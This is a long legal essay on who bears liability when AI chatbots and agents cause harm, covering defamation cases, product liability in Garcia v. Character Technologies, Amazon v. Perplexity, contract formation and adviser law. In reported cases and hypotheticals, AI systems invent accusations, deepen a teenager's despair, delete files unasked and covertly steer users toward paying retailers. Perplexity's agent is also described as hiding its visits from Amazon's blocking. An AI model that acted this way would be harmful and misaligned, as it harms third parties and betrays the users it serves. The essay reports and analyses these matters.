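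A faithful paraphrase is a harder case than either of the first two outputs. If the page calls the plumber a thief and the agent repeats this in new words, the model has written a new sentence, and Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could mean any newly created text loses protection. The material-contribution test favours protection, because the lie came from the page and the model didn't make it any more false. American courts will probably have to choose between these readings, because research agents mostly summarise.

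Responsibility for the review depends on what the user told the agent to write. If the user dictated the accusation, the agent did little more than a word processor does. If the user typed "leave him a bad review" and the agent invented the conviction, the developer's position resembles Meta's in *Bouck*. The user may be responsible too, since the statute allows for more than one provider. Either way, the review site received the words from outside and can use its safe harbour.

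### Would a "platform" label have shielded OpenAI?

Article 6 protects a host only for particular information, whatever the service's label or size. A village web forum can use it as much as Facebook can, and Facebook has no exemption for a post that Meta writes itself. This counts against the argument in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a liability shield by implying that the model's output was third-party material.

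The label would have changed little. For example, OpenAI can already claim the exemption for instructions and files that users upload to build custom GPTs, until it learns that some are illegal, because storing users' files is hosting whatever the Commission calls the whole service.

The Commission designated Google Search as a very large online search engine in 2023. In 2026, a Munich court still refused Google the hosting exemption for AI Overviews, which Google's own AI writes. The court looked at the text on the screen and found that Google was doing more than hosting. A platform designation might have given OpenAI's lawyers useful wording to quote, but they would still have had to show that a user supplied the answer.

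### False statements in American courts

OpenAI won the first of these cases to reach judgment, but it did not establish that it wasn't the speaker. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon discovered the error and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, would not have taken the claim as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

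Those facts were unusually good for OpenAI, because the output had one reader and he didn't believe it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has stronger facts. Google's AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. According to PPC Land, customers who believed this cancelled contracts, and some AI answers advised people to file complaints against the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, and that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

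The activist Robby Starbuck settled a similar claim against Meta in August 2025 and then sued Google. His complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*), so it can proceed to the exchange of evidence. Google did not rely on Section 230, and it accepted, for the purposes of the motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory.

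The ruling gives Starbuck only limited support, because at this stage a Delaware court decides only whether a claim is possible. The judge therefore accepted, for now, the allegation that Google's own AI had output a statement that it had shown falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. That statement is poor evidence, since a model does not ordinarily have access to records of its audience.

Fault will probably be the harder problem for Starbuck. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. No employee composed the statements, and he relies heavily on two notices he sent to Google's legal department before the listed statements appeared. If those notices described the same falsehoods and the responsible people ignored them, he has evidence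 of fault that Walters lacked. So even without a safe harbour, an American case may depend on whether anyone had already complained to the company.

### German courts and the AI summary

German claimants who want an injunction need not prove fault, and their cases have gone further. The first concerned Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on X from its own account. In August 2025 it posted that Campact, a German campaign group, received a large share of its funding from the federal government, but Campact denied receiving any federal money. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court issued an interim order against the account's operator, which had adopted the statement by presenting it on the account. The court thought readers would give Grok's claims special weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

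The Hamburg reasoning depends on whose account the agent posts from. It would be less help against a developer whose agent posted under a customer's name, because the customer might then appear to adopt the words.

In May 2026 the regional court in Munich considered statements by Google's AI Overview that linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. No user had posted these statements anywhere. When someone typed the name of one business, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search began with "Yes". The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

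LG München I (2026) held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that AI answers need checking. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a statement does not usually excuse whoever made it, and that a summary nobody could trust would be of little use. It also noted that the publishers could not sue the websites instead, because no website had made the accusation.

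Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the theory of liability more remarkable than the false statement itself. The judgment also has a narrower basis. The court said Google's duty to check might arise only after a complaint, and Google did not check the overview against its sources after the publishers complained in February. An appeal court could uphold the injunction on that ground alone. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International.

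Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company objected that Google's summaries named its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application. It held that users recognise the summaries as a new format for search results, and that third parties' web pages, not Google, determine the content.

The two outcomes are compatible. The Berlin court was applying trade mark law, where the test is whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, and the websites in that case did compare the perfumes. The overview in the Munich case contained accusations that were not on the websites it drew on. But the courts' reasoning about control conflicts, because the Munich court stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court thought Google did not steer the result.

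*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers Berlin's approach and warns that attributing every generated answer to the provider would expand liability and encourage excessive filtering. This concern is fair for a rule covering every summary. It has less force against a rule limited to claims that the sources don't contain, since the provider has both the summary and its sources and can compare them.

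Businesses that install someone else's chatbot can be liable too. In 2026 a German higher regional court ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose website assistant had invented specialist titles for its two doctors. The clinic argued that the system worked autonomously and that nobody could trace why it gave a particular answer. The judges rejected this argument, partly because a new instruction and a keyword filter had stopped the false answers after a consumer group complained.

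### The product label

A defamation claim needs a false statement about somebody. Many of the worst alleged harms from chatbots involve no such statement, for example when a companion bot encourages a teenager's despair. Product liability depends instead on whether a defect in the product caused the injury. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, which helps when nobody can say which engineering decision led to a particular answer.

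Treating software as a product can also help plaintiffs avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents were challenging Snap's design, not anything a user had published. Quinn Emanuel lists several later rulings that take the same approach.

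Software long escaped strict liability because product liability law developed around physical objects. An influential American summary of the law defines a product mainly as tangible property, and courts often treated software as a service or a way of conveying ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It said aeronautical charts, which other courts had classed as products, were different because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass.

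European law made a similar distinction. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI bots. She sued the company and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed, including product liability.

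The judge treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about design included the failure to verify users' ages and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, neither of which depends on what a particular bot says. It is less clear how to classify a bot's tendency to flatter or to claim to be human, because that design choice reaches the user only through words.

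*Garcia* is therefore an early ruling on what a plaintiff may argue, and the families and companies agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeal court or jury could test it. Related social media rulings have divided products in much the same way. In 2023 the federal judge handling thousands of claims about teenage addiction examined features such as parental controls one at a time and declined to decide whether Instagram or TikTok as a whole was a product. In the Massachusetts case that Crowell & Moring describes, the court also let claims about Instagram's design proceed despite Section 230.

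Analyzing an agent feature by feature works better than giving the whole agent a single label. Its purchasing tool, permission settings and confirmation screen look more like a product than its conversation does. If the agent deletes a folder without asking, a court can examine the missing confirmation step without deciding whether the model's output counts as speech.

### Europe's new rules for software

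The EU has settled part of the argument through legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, so developers can't avoid these rules by selling subscriptions. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

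The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

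But the directive compensates only certain harms to individuals: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A family could therefore have a claim if an agent wiped their photographs, but not if it moved their savings into a poor account, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The Munich publishers couldn't use it to recover for a damaged reputation either.

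Its treatment of information is also awkward for chatbots. A recital states that information, such as the content of media files or e-books, is not a product. A developer could argue that a dangerous answer is information, like the horseradish advice. The better reply is that a chatbot's answer, unlike a newspaper article, is generated by the product itself, working well or badly. The Court of Justice has not yet had to choose between these readings.

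### The speech and service objections

Character.AI's main constitutional defence was that its bots' output is speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The concern behind the defence is reasonable, because developers would have good reason to block novels, political argument and frank discussion of suicide if a court could call any upsetting conversation a defective product. Confining liability to features such as age checks partly addresses that concern, but developers would then not be liable for some of the behaviour that parents find most harmful.

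A company that calls the output its own speech also weakens any claim to be a mere carrier. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. LG München I accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the text and it did not express any person's conviction.

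One objection to treating chatbots as products rather than services is that strict liability suits mass-produced goods with a known use, while a chatbot gives each person a different answer. A Chinese court accepted a version of this argument in a case that became public in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about a university and received false details. When he objected, the app's reply promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

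The Hangzhou court held that the AI's promise did not bind the developer, because an AI system cannot form a legal intention and the company had not authorised the promise. Air Canada, by contrast, had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's bad advice. The Hangzhou court also refused to treat the app as a product, reasoning that a generative AI service has no specific use and therefore no workable standard for inspecting its quality. It applied ordinary fault liability and found that the developer had taken reasonable care by displaying prominent warnings and using common techniques to improve accuracy.

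The point about standards is serious for general-purpose agents, because nobody can list in advance every answer they should get right, but it applies better to accuracy than to safety. Under the European directive, the test is what safety people are entitled to expect given a product's reasonably foreseeable use. A court doesn't need a complete list of an agent's uses to decide that the agent should not delete files without permission or coach a child towards suicide.

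## The user's tool or a separate actor: access to websites and the making of contracts

When an agent enters a website or orders goods, courts have to decide whose act it was, a question lawyers call attribution. Since the software cannot be liable, the main candidates are the user who gave the instruction and the developer whose system worked out how to follow it. In August 2026, an American appeals court attributed the agent's actions to the user in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

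### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, that carries out tasks on websites. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes how it works when a user asks for a product on Amazon:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
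3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser follows the instructions, contacting Amazon again when it needs another page.

The appeals court took its clearest description of the system from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), Mozilla and others, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). In that description, Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer.

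Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that this evasion interfered with its security, and that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also objected that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon was more worried that shoppers would see fewer advertisements, according to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026). Both motives are plausible, and the legal question doesn't depend on which was stronger.

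### The March injunction

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

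On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney, in the federal trial court for northern California, barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supports the idea that the customer's permission isn't enough. Power Ventures ran a site that brought a person's social networks together. With its users' consent, it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held it liable. The judges reasoned by analogy that a bank can turn away someone who arrives carrying a shotgun, even if that person has a friend's key and permission to fetch jewellery from the friend's safe deposit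 box.

### Why the appeals court chose the user

The Ninth Circuit soon paused the injunction, and on 4 August a three-judge panel overturned it. The judges had seemed sceptical of Perplexity at the June hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026).

In Judge Milan Smith's opinion, the panel decided the case on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so it never reached the question of whose permission counted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this intentionally, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Between the user and Perplexity, the panel found that the user had accessed the computers, because the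 user's browser communicated with Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but doing so did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who used it. The definition of "whoever" that the panel quoted includes corporations, so Perplexity could have been the person who used the tool. The judges favored the user because of the route the data took.

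The same fact helped them to distinguish the earlier cases. In *Power Ventures*, the court focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial court decision, was closer to this case. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge found that this was not access to Meta's servers. The Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, since it navigates the site as well as reading it. But Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's extension, did not communicate directly with the website.

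The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties as well as civil ones, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

The wording of California's statute was more favorable to Amazon, because its definition of access can include *causing* input to a computer. The panel also rejected this claim, reasoning that the relevant prohibition still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. This is the least persuasive part of the opinion, because Perplexity's servers select the next step and instruct the Assistant to take it, which is at least arguably causing the access.

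### Paper towels and the postman

Amazon's best argument concerns requests that don't mention Amazon. In its petition for a rehearing, described in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon gives the example of a user who types "order paper towels". Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks the Amazon store, presents the user's stored login details and clicks through the protected pages. Amazon argues that this user never chose to visit Amazon, so Perplexity made all the decisions.

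"All" is an exaggeration, since the user wanted a purchase and had given the browser a way into the account. But the example exposes a weakness in the ruling. The panel described a user who "directs the Assistant to locate an item on Amazon.com", and many requests to a general-purpose agent are vaguer than that, which leaves more of the choice to the developer's system. The user who wanted £20,000 put to "better use" might not recognise the name of any website the agent visited.

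Amazon also attacked the court's reliance on the route of the data. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that, at an earlier stage of the appeal, Amazon compared Perplexity to someone who sends a mail bomb and blames the postman. The route alone cannot settle who accessed a site. A criminal who secretly takes over thousands of home computers and uses them to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly, but no court would say the computers' owners were the intruders. Comet's user, by contrast, knows the Assistant is shopping and asked it to. The ruling is therefore easier to defend if it rests on both the user's direction and the user's connection.

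The Software & Information Industry Association backed Amazon's petition for rehearing and argued that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association also argued that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant.

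The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the appeal ruling. It argues that large companies use the CFAA to bully newcomers whose tools give people other ways to use a website. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the trial court's decision "a shockingly poor effort". He approves of the appeal ruling but warns that Perplexity may still lose on other grounds (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

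Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's post on his blog, added more doubtful comments. He points to two older cases that are hard to reconcile. In *Cablevision*, a company let customers record television programmes on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocking. One way to reconcile the cases is to say that a software provider becomes the legal actor once it does enough to help its users. Goldman objects that nobody knows where that line is, so companies would need expensive litigation to find out.

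### What the ruling leaves open

The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only what "access" means in these statutes, on the evidence about Comet available so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be accessing a site itself. An agent that runs in a browser on the developer's own servers would obviously test this, because the developer's computers would then contact Amazon directly. Law firms have already begun to base design advice on that distinction.

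A footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. *hiQ v. LinkedIn* shows why that right is valuable. hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that this was probably not hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

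A contract claim against Perplexity is more awkward because Amazon's customers were the ones who agreed to its terms when they opened their accounts. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity accepted the terms itself or wrongfully led customers to break them. Amazon could sue the customers, but few retailers want to do that. A hacking claim against customers also looks weak. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA by searching a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for a prohibited purpose. A shopper who sends an agent into her own account is in a similar position.

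On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for a rehearing (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so the case continues in the trial court. Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. If Amazon proves that the servers do more than the judges believed, the ruling will lose much of its factual basis.

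Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon argues that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's refusal, much as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is reasonable for a company that resells a restaurant's meals, but less so for software that a customer uses in her own account. Under the ruling, Amazon can still block agents by technical means, but it cannot rely on these two statutes when an agent built like Comet gets through.

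### Who has made the contract

The panel did not decide who has to pay for the paper towels, and the answer could differ from its answer on who accessed the site. If a developer ran the browser on its own servers, a court might find that the developer accessed Amazon, but the order would still list the user's name, address and card.

A contract normally requires two parties to show that they agree. An agent has no legal capacity to agree to anything, and its user may never see the terms. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, addresses this problem. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond without a human reviewing it. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they had done. A person can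 also form one with a program, as when buying from an online shop.

UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters explain in their official comments that this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they describe as a tool. They had simple programs in mind, but they foresaw software that could learn from experience and write its own new instructions, and they suggested that courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to account for it. A modern shopping agent therefore fits this category much better than it fits most of the law's other categories for software.

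The more limited federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have to use other law to decide whether the action is attributable to that person.

In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact in whole or in part. It covers systems that act without human review, including those whose behaviour is hard to predict. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's acts. If they haven't, the law attributes an act to the person who used the system to perform it, even if no human reviewed the transaction.

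### A company's own chatbot

The same principle applies when the business uses the software instead of the customer. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

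Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

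*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because it does not bind other courts and the tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had relied on the chatbot's answer. The decision is therefore compatible with the Hangzhou ruling, which also depended on whether the company had been careless.

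Neither decision means that a company must honour whatever a customer can get its software to agree to. In 2023 a man got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. He could hardly have believed the dealer meant it, and courts have long refused to let people take advantage of offers they know to be mistakes.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

In a more ordinary case, a user asks for one pack of paper towels and her agent orders forty. If the agent is her tool, the order counts as hers and she owes the shop for forty packs.

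Under UETA, an individual who makes an error in dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This protects a person who types 40 instead of 4 on a site with no confirmation page. It probably does not protect a user whose own agent got the number wrong, since the official comments limit the rule to errors made by individuals and leave errors by programs to the general law of mistake. Most shops also provide an opportunity to correct errors by showing a confirmation page, which the agent will have clicked through.

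The general law of mistake offers little more relief. When only one party is mistaken, an American court will usually cancel the contract only if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Under a similar rule in the UNCITRAL model law, the seller cannot rely on an agent's act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An order for forty thousand packs might alert a seller to a mistake, but an order for forty might not, because it could be for an office.

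It is also unclear what a seller "knows" when its side of the sale is automated too. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), after trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew or believed from when he wrote it until the trades. He had not expected the other side to trade under a mistake, so the contracts stood. The judges could reason this way because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The method works less well for an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that led to its decision.

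Consumer law often solves the problem more simply. Shoppers in the EU can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the user or the agent made the error. But this right doesn't cover hotel rooms for particular dates or most travel tickets, which people are likely to delegate to an agent. The United States has no equivalent general right for online purchases, so buyers there depend mainly on the shop's returns policy.

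The user could try to recover the money from the agent's developer instead. But the developer's contract with her will often limit its liability, and Europe's new product-liability rules do not cover purely financial loss. She is therefore likely to bear the cost of an error that she did not make and could not easily have predicted. It is defensible for her to bear that cost rather than the shop, because the shop cannot see what she asked for. It is much harder to justify her bearing it rather than the developer, who can test the agent and add a confirmation step before large orders.

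### "Agent" in the law of agency

Software developers have borrowed only part of the centuries-old legal meaning of "agent". At common law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees with another person, the principal, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An estate agent or a company's buyer can be an agent in this sense. The agent can make contracts that bind the principal, and must in return be loyal, follow instructions and take reasonable care.

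A program cannot be an agent in this sense. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that a malfunction does not change this, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. The Ninth Circuit reached the same conclusion under a statute, using the phrase "tool, not a person."

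The difference affects who pays for the forty packs:

| Question | Human assistant | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order bind the user? | Only if the assistant had authority, seemed to the shop to have it because of something the user did, or the user later accepts the order | Usually, because the order counts as the user's own act |
| Can the shop sue whoever placed the order? | Yes, if the assistant wrongly claimed to have authority | No, because the software is not a person |
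| Does whoever placed the order owe the user loyalty? | Yes | No, though the developer may have duties of its own |
| May it secretly take a commission from the shop? | No, unless the user consents | Agency law doesn't forbid it unless the developer is itself the user's agent |

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed applying the idea of authority to software, so that a user would be responsible for what the program had authority to do and not for every error. This matches most people's sense of fairness better than the tool theory does, but it works less well for the case in the table's second row. When a human assistant exceeds her authority, the shop can recover its loss from her. Software has no money, so the same rule would move the loss to a shop that had done nothing wrong, unless the law also made the developer pay.

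The larger gap in the tool theory concerns loyalty. Someone who hires a human buyer can object if the buyer favours a supplier who pays her. If an AI agent steered its user towards paper towels from a retailer that pays the developer, the user would have no such objection under the tool theory, because a tool owes no duty of loyalty. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), uses agency law to describe such problems but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

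A court could close part of the gap by treating the developer, which unlike the software is a legal person, as the user's agent. Agency depends on what the parties agreed and did, so the label in the terms of service would not settle the question. A company that invites people to hand over their shopping, and whose servers determine each step, has arguably agreed to act for them. But most software companies do not take on that role merely by supplying a program, and a court would need to find that the user kept control over the company's work, not just over an app.

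Such a finding would also be awkward for Perplexity, whose defence against Amazon was that the user acts and Perplexity only supplies the tool. The more a developer does to choose the shop and complete the purchase, the stronger the user's case that the developer owes her loyalty, and the stronger the shop's case that the developer, not the user, accessed its website. For AI agents that handle money, brokerage law may impose some similar duties without anyone having to prove an agency relationship.

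## Adviser, broker or payment service: agents that handle money

American law treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, who must put the client's interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. Using a software tool does not create this duty of loyalty. Brokers have lighter duties than advisers, and payment firms mainly have to follow customers' instructions and refund unauthorised payments. The developer of an AI agent takes on these duties only if the developer itself belongs to one of these categories.

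### The American test for an adviser

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is someone who receives compensation, is in the business of advising others, and gives advice about securities such as shares, bonds and funds. In 1987 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, published a broad reading of all three elements. Compensation means any economic benefit, even if the adviser doesn't charge separately for advice or someone other than the client pays. Someone who recommends specific securities more than rarely is in the business of advising, even if it isn't their main business.

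Read that way, the test nearly covers a general-purpose assistant. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks where to invest for retirement, and the assistant names an index fund. The developer has received money, the fund is a security, and the assistant probably has many similar conversations every day. The result would differ if the assistant named a savings account, because an ordinary bank deposit is not usually a security.

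The developer's best reply is that it isn't giving the advice. It never chose the fund, has no investment method and sells help with everything from recipes to tax forms. That describes the business fairly, but the recommendation still came from the company's product, and the customer didn't write it. American courts do not seem to have decided whether that is enough to make the developer an adviser.

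### *Lowe* and impersonal advice

The Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after his convictions for offences that included taking a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters about shares, and the SEC tried to stop him.

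The Court ruled for Lowe. His newsletters contained disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, he offered them to the general public, and he did not time them to market events. They were also impersonal, because he did not tailor them to any subscriber's portfolio or needs. Three justices reached the same result on First Amendment grounds. They thought the government may license someone who personally handles a client's affairs, but not someone who only publishes opinions.

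A market summary that an assistant sends to every subscriber each morning would have a good claim to this exclusion, but an answer based on what one subscriber has said about her salary and mortgage would not. In 2000 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss an SEC case against a stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who allegedly sold tips to subscribers online and also advised some of them individually by email. Nearly all of a chatbot's answers are likewise addressed to individuals.

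Comparisons of funds are harder to classify. In letters to information companies during the 1990s, SEC staff accepted that a service was not giving advice if it used publicly available data, did not select the data too narrowly, and did not arrange them in a way that suggested buying or selling a security. A table of funds sorted by cost should therefore not count as advice, but marking one fund "best for you" should make it advice.

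### How robo-advisers came to register

Automated portfolio services, often called robo-advisers, were classified with little dispute. Companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront ask a new customer about her age, income, goals and tolerance for losses. An algorithm assigns her a mix of low-cost funds, and the software buys them and adjusts the mix without asking each time. The company typically charges about a quarter of one percent of the portfolio a year. A business that charges people to manage their investments can hardly argue that it doesn't advise them, so these companies registered as investment advisers. Betterment also has an affiliate registered as a broker, which keeps the two roles legally separate.

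SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that an adviser's duties apply even if the client never speaks to a person. They worried that a questionnaire might collect too little information to support a suitable recommendation, or that contradictory answers might go unaddressed. In 2022 three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over their robo-adviser, which kept part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab earned money by lending out the cash but did not tell clients that its own analysis showed holding it would leave them worse off under most market conditions.

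One SEC rule describes a chatbot quite well. Small advisers usually register with a state, but those that advise through an interactive website or app can register with the SEC instead. As amended in 2024, the rule covers advice that software generates from personal information the client supplies. It only determines where a company that already meets the definition of an adviser should register.

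A general assistant is harder to classify than a robo-adviser because not all of its users come for investment advice. A registered adviser must appoint a compliance officer, keep records of its recommendations and act as a fiduciary towards its clients. If the assistant's developer registered, it would have to work out whether its clients were all its users or only those who had asked about funds, and whether a user who asked once was still a client three months later.

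### The American test for a broker

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as anyone "engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities for the account of others", but it does not define "effecting". Courts consider several facts together, including whether the person earns commission on trades, looks for investors, advises on an investment's merits, negotiates, or handles customers' money.

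*SEC v. Coinbase* (2024) is the most useful precedent for agents. Coinbase's wallet app let people trade crypto-assets on outside exchanges. The app compared prices and passed on users' instructions, and Coinbase charged a 1% fee. A federal judge in New York nevertheless dismissed the claim that the wallet made Coinbase an unregistered broker. Users kept control of their assets and made their own decisions, and the app did not recommend trades or negotiate for them. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025.

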